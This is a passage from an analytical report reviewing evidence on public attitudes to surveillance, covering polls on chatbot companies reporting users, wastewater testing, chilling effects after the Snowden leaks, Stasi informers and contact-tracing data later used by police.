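About 61 per cent of respondents said they understood the agencies' work "slightly" or "not at all", and 7 per cent said "a lot". Only 15 per cent were fully aware that agencies may collect data on people in Britain without their knowledge.

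The panel members had time to learn about the agencies. Carter reports in *79% Support Personal Data Being Processed to Investigate Crime* that many had assumed the agencies worked with very little oversight, and were surprised and reassured to hear what an agency has to do before it collects data. They wanted the public to hear more about these safeguards. But Computer Weekly reports that people became more concerned when they learned what the agencies do, such as collecting facial recognition data.

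Powell and colleagues infer that greater awareness of oversight would probably increase trust significantly. It may, but 33 people who gave up their time to study the subject are a small and unusual group, and their reaction depends on what the organisers chose to tell them. A description of the legal safeguards that left out MI5's years of unlawful data retention would be accurate but give too favourable an impression. There is also weak evidence that understanding does not lead to trust. *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), a survey of 101 American adults, found no clear link between how well people understood a contact-tracing app's privacy protections and how much they trusted it.

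### Should an AI company report its users?

Pollsters have asked about AI companies reporting their users, though apparently never in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The best poll is from Canada, where the Angus Reid Institute surveyed 4,005 adults between 11 and 17 March 2026, a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It asked whether companies like OpenAI should have a legal duty to tell the authorities when someone discusses illegal or potentially illegal topics with a chatbot. According to the institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), 32 per cent said yes, even if the activity was only potentially illegal, 45 per cent said yes, but only if it was illegal, 9 per cent said no, and 15 per cent were unsure.

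The institute's headline figure, that three-quarters of Canadians want companies to report lawbreakers, combines the two kinds of yes. The distinction between them is crucial for weapons work, because someone who asks how to grow anthrax may have committed no crime, and Anthropic could not establish what any of the scientists in its five biology cases intended. A company that reported only illegal activity would report hardly any cases like these. Only the 32 per cent clearly supported the kind of reporting that weapons detection needs. That support was 17 per cent among men aged 18 to 34 and 46 per cent among women aged 55 and over.

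In a second Canadian survey, 77 per cent of respondents wanted chatbot companies to have to report suspected violence (El Shennawy 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report*). The respondents were subscribers to one business news site who chose to reply, so the result is weak evidence of what Canadians in general think.

Americans gave a very different answer to a broader question. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,003 US citizens in mid-June, 62 per cent said technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' privacy than to co-operate with the government against terrorism and crime, and 20 per cent said the reverse. The gap may reflect differences between the questions as well as between the countries. The Canadian question invited people to think of a recent massacre that a phone call might have prevented,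 while the American one was about a general principle and came a few days after Congress had let Section 702 lapse.

About 79 per cent of the Americans surveyed wanted platforms to be required to notify users when a government agency requests their data. In a weapons case, immediate notice would warn the plotter. A law could delay the notice until the investigation was over, but pollsters would have to ask whether people would be satisfied with that.

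YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* comes closer to the question of scanning, and found that 27 per cent of Americans considered it always morally acceptable to use AI to detect and report illegal content online, 43 per cent sometimes acceptable, and 14 per cent never. Many of the 43 per cent presumably had particular content in mind, perhaps child abuse images. In the same survey, only 28 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 26 per cent had that much confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Many people therefore accept this kind of monitoring in principle but doubt both the companies and the government that would carry it out or supervise it.

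Chatbot users also regard their conversations as unusually private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email. Nearly half had nonetheless discussed their health with ChatGPT. Some may not know who can see what they type. CyberInsider describes a 2026 survey in which only 25 per cent of respondents knew that courts or the police might be able to subpoena chatbot records, and 14 per cent mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products and benefits from such findings, paid for that survey.

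### Attitudes to testing sewage

People are much less worried about sewage monitoring. LaJoie, Holm and colleagues (2022), in *Nationwide public perceptions regarding the acceptance of using wastewater*, surveyed 3,083 Americans and included a question directly about weapons detection. About nine in ten thought sewer monitoring should look for terrorist threats such as anthrax, nearly as many as wanted it to look for disease. Sewage is a poor place to find an anthrax attack, so respondents were endorsing the aim without needing to know whether the method would achieve it.

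Approval of sewage testing depended on its purpose, as approval did in the Turing Institute's survey. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a review, cites a public survey in which 91 per cent supported testing sewage for disease, but only 46 per cent for signs of mental illness and 35 per cent for lifestyle. Support also fell as the area covered became smaller and less anonymous. The public therefore seems to share the worry that a sample from one building can be traced to named individuals.

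*Exploration of Public Perceptions of Wastewater Surveillance, United States, June 2024* analyses 2,024 answers people wrote in their own words. Two-thirds (66.3 per cent) reported no concerns and 14.1 per cent had some, while the rest were mostly uncertain or had not heard of the testing. But 43 per cent of those with no concerns made their support conditional on trusting the agencies involved. They make up about 29 per cent of the whole sample, twice the share with concerns, and a scandal could presumably change their minds. Some people trusted their local health department because of its work during the pandemic. Others feared that officials would use the data for purposes other than health, or that bad results would stigmatise a neighbourhood.

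In *Ethical considerations of wastewater-based disease surveillance*, an interview study, members of the public strongly supported wastewater testing but wanted officials to "let people know what's going on". Publishing the aims and results would be easy for a health agency. Such openness is harder for a system like BioWatch, whose operators keep the locations of the samplers secret.

### How a survey experiment works

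Unlike an ordinary poll, a survey experiment can show what changes people's minds. Researchers randomly assign respondents to receive different descriptions of a programme. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference.

A conjoint study varies several features at once. Suppose researchers invent programmes for checking AI chats for weapons work. Each programme keeps the chats for either 30 days or five years, is run by either the company or the government, and either does or doesn't need a judge's approval before anyone contacts the police. That makes eight possible programmes. If 1,000 people each see five random pairs and choose the programme they prefer from each, they will see 10,000 programmes in total, counting repeats, and about half will need a judge's approval. If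 people choose 56 per cent of the programmes that need approval and 44 per cent of those that don't, then requiring approval raises the chance that a programme is chosen by 12 percentage points, on average across the other features.

Respondents may choose a programme that none of them would accept, because anyone who dislikes both programmes in a pair still has to choose one unless the researchers also let people reject both.

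### Which features change people's minds

The Pew Research Center ran a simple survey experiment in July 2013, a few weeks after Snowden's first leaks. It asked 2,002 American adults whether they favoured the government's collection of phone and email data, and randomly varied how it described the collection. In 2020, Marcel Jonker and colleagues used a conjoint design to ask 900 people in the Netherlands about hypothetical contact-tracing apps, and predicted how many would install each one.

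| Comparison | Lower figure | Higher figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: description omits or mentions court approval | 25% | 37% | 12 points |
| Pew: description omits or mentions fighting terrorism | 26% | 35% | 9 points |
| Jonker: worst or best app design | 59.3% | 65.7% | 6.4 points |
| Jonker: aged 75 and over or 15 to 34, most realistic app | 45.6% | 79.4% | 33.8 points |

Oversight and purpose both affected support for the programme in Pew's experiment, but no version won a majority. In the Dutch study, the gap between the oldest and youngest respondents was more than five times the gap between the best and worst designs.

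Other experiments also suggest that respondents' attitudes and backgrounds matter more than the design. *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?* (2020) reports an experiment with 1,963 Americans that varied whether the app stored data centrally, whether it used location, who provided it and how it described the security risks. These features mattered less to whether people would install the app than their general concern about privacy, their fear of the virus, their wish to help others and their demographic background.

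The evidence on who people want to hold the data is mixed. *Apps Against the Spread* (2020) summarises a study in which people preferred apps that stored data on users' own phones. *Towards Mass Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps* (2020), a conjoint study of 300 people in Germany, also supports the privacy-protecting designs that most European countries chose. When an organisation holds the data, some research on these apps finds that people prefer a government body to a company such as Apple or Microsoft. Views also differ between government bodies. In the 2026 YouGov survey, 35 per cent of Americans thought companies should always or usually give the FBI customers' data on request, but only 25 per cent said this of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national health agency.

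Tran and colleagues gave ChatGPT users imaginary cases of data sharing and varied seven features. Consent and the removal of identifying details made sharing more acceptable. The recipient and purpose of the sharing had no significant effect. This seems to contradict the British findings about purpose, but Tran and colleagues compared research with advertising and did not test preventing a massacre as a purpose. With 300 respondents, they could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

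These results partly support Jonathan Fischbach's four factors. Court approval, consent and who holds the data have each mattered in at least one study. No study seems to have tested his remaining factor, whether the government can prosecute people with data they supplied themselves.

A time limit ought to help too. *Apps Against the Spread* summarises a survey of France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States in which one of the main reasons people gave for refusing a contact-tracing app was fear that government surveillance would continue after the pandemic. But time limits and restrictions on use are promises that a government can break, as Singapore's did when it let the police use contact-tracing data.

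### Prior trust in government

In the same five countries, people with less trust in their government were less willing to install the app. This probably partly explains why design features have such modest effects. Requiring a judge to approve each search reassures respondents only if they believe that the judge will be independent and the agency honest, and people who distrust the government have little reason to believe either.

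Researchers find it hard to measure how far trust outweighs design, because they can randomly vary whether an imaginary programme includes a judge but not how much a person trusts the government. People who trust the government also tend to differ from others in age, politics and experience of the police, any of which might explain their answers. The comparison also undervalues good design a little, because a safeguard that means little to a sceptic in a two-minute questionnaire might earn trust over ten years of working properly.

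People can also readily accept surveillance where they have little protection from it. *Apps Against the Spread* reports its own experiment on about 1,000 people in each of Germany, the United States and China. Acceptance was highest in China, where respondents even preferred apps that collected personal data, while Germans and Americans preferred anonymity. Some Chinese respondents may have been wary of criticising a government app. Even sincere acceptance would not show that they were well protected, because Chinese citizens have far less power than Germans or Americans to challenge state surveillance in court.

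Support for mass surveillance may discourage people from volunteering. During the pandemic, Israel's security service tracked people's phones without their consent while the health ministry offered a voluntary app. *How mass surveillance can crowd out installations of COVID-19 contact tracing apps* (2021) analyses a survey of 519 Israelis and finds that those who viewed the mass tracking favourably were less likely to install the app, perhaps because they thought the state was already tracing contacts. The survey cannot prove this, but anyone planning a volunteer network of radiation detectors alongside a compulsory system should consider the possibility.

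### Questions that assume the answer

YouGov also asked the Americans whether they would sacrifice more privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism. About 34 per cent would, 38 per cent would not, and 28 per cent were unsure. The question assumes that surveillance works and that safety requires giving up privacy. *Developing the Citizen Summit Method*, an article on deliberation in nine EU countries, describes criticism that this framing treats privacy and security as abstract quantities, separate from the institutions people deal with. A respondent may value both but doubt that a particular agency will provide the security.

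Small changes in what a question describes can turn minority support into majority support. In the same survey, only 20 per cent thought collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data was justified to combat terrorism and crime, and 59 per cent called it an unnecessary intrusion. But 66 per cent accepted government monitoring of a citizen's phone calls, nearly all of them only if the citizen was under investigation for a crime. An older review, *Public Feeling on Privacy Security Surveillance* (2015), found a similar preference for targeted over blanket monitoring in Britain and the EU. It also found that people could consider a technology useful and still believe security agencies abused it.

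Stated intentions are an even less reliable guide. Around 75 per cent of respondents in the five-country survey said they would install a contact-tracing app, but about 28 per cent regularly used the official one in England and Wales. The Dutch researchers predicted that 64.1 per cent would install the most realistic version of their app, but the government's app had fewer than 6 million downloads in a country of more than 17 million people.

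### The people the averages leave out

YouGov's respondents were more willing to approve monitoring of some groups than of people in general. About 36 per cent thought it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of Muslims, while only 24 per cent said the same of US citizens, although many American Muslims are citizens. Muslims are roughly 1 per cent of American adults, so a representative sample of 1,003 would contain about ten of them. That is too few to measure Muslims' own views of being monitored, though a poll of this size can measure what other Americans think about it.

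Polling on weapons detection runs into the same difficulty with other groups. The customers whose DNA orders raise flags are mostly biologists, and a poll of 3,000 adults will include hardly any of them. Pollsters would have to recruit these customers separately, as Savanta did with young adults. They would also need separate samples of amateur biologists, nuclear medicine patients and people with family in countries under sanctions.

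No published survey experiment seems to address detecting weapons of mass destruction, apart from questions like the one about anthrax in sewage. But a survey by Darren Davis and Brian Silver may indicate how a worse threat might affect opinion. They surveyed Americans from November 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, and found that people who felt more threatened were more willing to give up civil liberties. People with little trust in the federal government were less willing to do so, however threatened they felt. If that still holds, warnings about a deadlier weapon would increase support for surveillance mainly among people who already trusted the government.

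## Changes in behaviour and trust after surveillance is introduced or revealed

Researchers study what people do about surveillance, rather than what they say, by comparing behaviour before and after the public suddenly learned of a programme. The date they have used most often is 6 June 2013, when newspapers began to publish the documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about PRISM, a programme that collects data from American technology companies under Section 702.

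### Wikipedia readers after the leaks

Reading an encyclopaedia article about dirty bombs is legal, so a fall in readers after the leaks could be a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. The articles matched the terrorism keywords on a list the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Six concern weapons of mass destruction or their materials: dirty bomb, nuclear, nuclear enrichment, weapons-grade, chemical weapon and biological weapon.

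He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.62 for all 48 subjects and about 3.0 for the six weapons subjects.

Penney fitted one straight line to the monthly views before June 2013 and another to those after it. The gap between the lines measures any sudden fall, and the difference in slope measures any change in trend. His main results leave out the article on Hamas, because wars in Gaza raised its views to as much as 17 times their usual level. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month, but they fell by about 694,000 in June and by about 26,000 a month after that.

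| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Trend in monthly views |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% | Changed from rising to falling |
| The 30 most sensitive of these | 26% | Changed from rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security | 19%, or 7% after a correction | No clear change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | Falling throughout |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Rising throughout |

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its views that month, the leaks can account for only about 10 percentage points of the fall in views of the terrorism articles. Even that is uncertain, because views of the domestic security articles, which were supposed to be unaffected, fell by 19 per cent. Penney writes that this fall was not statistically significant, but his table of results gives a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. The fall shrank to 7 per cent and lost significance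 only when he corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the previous month's.

### Two expert witnesses disagree

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's research in a lawsuit against the National Security Agency (NSA). Salzberg (2019), a statistician the government hired to respond, objected in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the leaks.

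*Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) includes graphs of views of the four articles that people had rated most sensitive, which covered improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Penney said that views of each had risen until June and then dropped abruptly. But people would look up these subjects after a bombing, so a surge of interest in April that then faded could produce a similar pattern. The article on chemical weapons probably also gained many new readers because of the news, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013.

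The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but noted that he had counted only desktop views. According to Salzberg, the mobile share of Wikipedia's traffic grew from about 12 per cent to 32 per cent over the period. If total readership had stayed the same, desktop views would have fallen by 23 per cent, from 88 to 68 in every 100. The shift to mobile was gradual, so it could explain a downward trend but not a sudden fall in one month. A summer dip might explain part of that fall, since a Wikimedia witness acknowledged that traffic declines when schools are closed.

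After roughly adjusting for mobile readers, Salzberg also found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their level in 2012 to 2014.

Penney and Salzberg worked for opposing sides in the lawsuit, and no trial tested their statistics because an appeals court ended the case in 2021 to protect state secrets. Penney's results make a modest, temporary chilling effect plausible, but given Salzberg's later data, they don't support his suggestion that the effect may be permanent. Penney also could not tell whether people who avoided Wikipedia read about the same subjects elsewhere.

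### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) examined searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners during 2013. Nearly half the terms came from a Homeland Security list, and the rest were potentially embarrassing subjects and the year's most popular searches. Almost 6,000 people each rated how likely one term was to get somebody into trouble with the government or with a friend.

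Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent after the leaks. People outside the United States also searched less for personally sensitive terms. The Homeland Security list includes terms such as "nerve agent", but the main results don't separate weapons of mass destruction from other security subjects.

The study's main weakness is its data. Google publishes an index from 0 to 100 rather than the number of searches, and the main results stop at the end of 2013. The estimate also changed between versions. Penney cites a fall of 5 per cent, but Salzberg says a 2017 version, which adjusted for more variables, found a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the dip was short-lived. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), on the statistics blog StatsChat, called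 it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, but accepted that there had been a small, definite change.

Few people moved to more private services. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a private search engine, had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. Daily users of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, rose from under one million to over five million during 2013 before settling at two to three million. This rise is poor evidence of public alarm, because Tor's developers attributed most of it to a network of hijacked computers.

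### Trust in the NSA before and after the leaks

American opinion turned against the programmes in the months after the leaks. In Pew polls that Marthews and Tucker cite, 50 per cent of Americans approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data in July 2013 and 44 per cent disapproved. By January 2014, 53 per cent disapproved.

A little over half of Americans viewed the NSA favourably when Pew asked in autumn 2013, and about the same share did in early 2015. These polls do not show how much trust the agency lost after the leaks began in June 2013, because pollsters had rarely asked about it before then. The leaks may have done lasting damage before the first poll, or they may have done little.

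A longer series of Pew polls began before the leaks. Pew asked people whether they worried more that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough to protect the country.

| Date | Gone too far | Not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 32% | 47% |
| July 2013 | 47% | 35% |
| September 2014 | 35% | 50% |

Public opinion had nearly returned to its earlier position within 15 months of the leaks. Congress did not end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records until June 2015, so that reform cannot have caused the change. The more likely cause is Islamic State, which captured much of northern Iraq and murdered two American journalists in the summer of 2014. Fear of an attack seems to have increased support for surveillance without restoring the public's trust.

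Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* found that searches about the NSA soared after the leaks and then fell fairly quickly, though some months later they were still about twice as common as before the leaks.

Some groups may have reacted more strongly than the public. In a November 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28 per cent of the American writers who replied said they had censored themselves because of the revelations. Writers worried about surveillance were probably more likely to reply.

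### Experiments on self-censorship

In an experiment Elizabeth Stoycheff reported in 2016, some of the 255 participants, chosen at random, saw a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. Random assignment avoids the problem of outside events, such as bombings and school holidays, that could also change behaviour. All the participants then read an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. Among those who thought most others disagreed with them, the reminder made some less willing to speak out, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified. If this is right, people can support a surveillance programme and still speak less freely because of it. However, the study measured only what people said they would do about a single post.

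In a 2024 study of a more basic reaction, Kiley Seymour and colleagues had 54 students look for faces in images that were hard to see, and told some of them that cameras were watching. Those students noticed the faces almost a second sooner than the others, although they reported little concern about the cameras. Being watched may therefore affect people without their realising it. But noticing a face quickly is very different from avoiding a research topic, and the sample was small.

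Not every study finds an effect. Penney cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk of exposure online did not change how much people valued their privacy or make their behaviour more conventional, though that risk came from publicity rather than from a government. He also mentions a large body of research on the "privacy paradox", which finds that people who say they care about privacy often do little to protect it.

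No published experiment seems to have tested whether biologists ask an AI model fewer legitimate questions once they know that a classifier screens for weapons work. An AI company could test this fairly easily by showing some users a clear notice about the monitoring and counting their later questions by subject, though it would have to tell the other users about the monitoring when the test ended.

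### Informers in East Germany

The best evidence of long-term harm comes from a dictatorship, East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared parts of the country where the secret police, the Stasi, had more informers in the 1980s with parts where they had fewer. After reunification, people in areas with more informers trusted one another and public institutions less, and had lower incomes.

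Simply comparing counties with more and fewer informers could be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. The researchers therefore compared counties on either side of regional borders. Suppose one county had three informers per 1,000 people and its neighbour had five, mainly because different regional offices ran the Stasi there. The two counties would have had much the same history, farms and factories, so a difference in trust after 1990 would more plausibly be due to the informers. They combined this with a second method, which uses features of the Stasi's administration to isolate differences in informer numbers that local conditions did not cause.

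The method assumes that nothing else important changed at those borders, but regional officials also influenced things such as investment and schools, which could have affected later incomes. An earlier version of the paper, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016), reports that other explanations did not account for the results. It also reports lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away through the 1990s and 2000s.

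The Stasi is an imperfect guide to surveillance in democracies. Its informers were often colleagues or friends, and their reports could end someone's career or lead to prison. East Germans could not vote the government out or challenge it before an independent judge. After 1991 they could read their files and learn who had betrayed them, which may have damaged trust. The study also compares heavy surveillance with somewhat lighter surveillance, so it can't show what would have happened with none.

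Software that checks DNA orders doesn't make people suspicious of their friends. A closer parallel in a democracy would be a scheme that asked laboratory staff to report one another, or officials who recruited informers inside a minority community. Digital surveillance may still cause harm of its own, since it can cover far more people. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, consider it much more pervasive than older forms of surveillance and easier to study.

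### Singapore's contact-tracing promise

Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones, and later small tokens, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. Anyone who tested positive uploaded these records to the government, which used them to find the person's contacts. In June 2020, a minister said the data was purely for contact tracing.

In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The first minister then admitted that he had not been thinking of the criminal procedure law when he made his promise, and said that the police had already used this power in a murder case. In February parliament limited police use of the data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime, including terrorism and murder, and made misuse of the data an offence. This made the rules clearer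 but did not restore the original promise, because parliament had approved a narrower form of function creep.

People kept using the system. Nearly 80 per cent of residents had the app or a token when the news broke. Over the next month, according to the government, a few hundred people asked it to delete their data, while several hundred thousand joined. But the government had already announced that people would need TraceTogether to enter many public places, and it enforced this from May 2021, so even people who no longer believed the minister had a reason to keep using it. The figures are therefore very weak evidence about trust. Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, is also a weak guide to how voters in a more competitive democracy would react.

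Western Australia had a similar scandal in 2021, when it emerged that police had used records from the SafeWA check-in app in criminal investigations. The state parliament then banned the practice altogether. This went further than Singapore's response, but nobody seems to have measured whether it restored trust.

### Apps that kept the data on phones

The official app for England and Wales, released in September 2020, worked differently. Phones exchanged random codes and stored them. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the system published that user's codes, and every other phone compared them with the codes it had stored. The government held no list of who had met whom, so it could not give one to the police.

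The difference mattered within weeks. In October 2020 the government let English police ask whether human contact tracers had told particular people to isolate, but this did not apply to people told only through the app. The promise to app users held because of how engineers had built the app, whereas people who dealt with the human tracers had to rely on a policy that ministers could change.

Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the British app prevented roughly 300,000 to 600,000 infections in its first three months, although only about 28 per cent of the population used it regularly. A voluntary system can therefore do a lot of good with far fewer users than Singapore had. Almost nobody in Britain had to use the app, so its lower uptake doesn't mean the British trusted it less than Singaporeans trusted theirs.

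Germany's official Covid app kept contact records on users' phones, while many restaurants used Luca, a private app whose check-in records health offices could unlock. In late 2021, police in Mainz who were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall persuaded a health office to obtain Luca data. Prosecutors later acknowledged that the request had no legal basis, and some politicians urged people to delete Luca. Several states soon stopped paying for the app, but they were also giving up on tracing every contact as the Omicron variant spread, so it is hard to say how much the scandal contributed to their decision.

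### When trust recovers

A case in Pakistan suggests that people who are free to refuse a health service may do so after learning that it was used for spying. In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties and found that vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent where that support was higher. The Taliban also spread propaganda against vaccines at the time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the news. In 2014 the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes in this way.

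Prior distrust probably made the damage worse in Pakistan, and it might do the same in a community that has already been singled out, like the Muslims whose mosques the FBI checked for radiation. The effects of personal betrayal may also last longer than anger at a distant agency. East Germany abolished the Stasi and opened its files, which is about as much as a state can do to repair trust, yet differences in trust persisted for years. After Snowden's disclosures, Americans' support for anti-terrorism policies recovered much sooner and with much less reform, although their trust in the NSA may not have.

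These explanations are plausible, but there are too few cases to test them. The cases differ in the kind of government, the harm done, the level of threat and people's freedom to refuse, and any of these could explain why one public seemed to recover and another did not. Fixing the law quickly might also help, but it is hard to tell whether it did in Singapore, because participation was compulsory. MI5's unlawful data retention provides little evidence, because nobody has shown that it reduced public trust.

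To learn more, researchers would need to survey the same people before a disclosure, soon after it and again after any reform. Scandals are usually unpredictable, but researchers can collect data before a planned programme begins. The American rules on DNA screening take full effect in October 2027, so there is still time to ask biologists how much they trust their suppliers and the FBI, and to record what they order. If the FBI later used flagged orders for some other purpose, researchers would have a baseline, which they lacked for the NSA disclosures in 2013.
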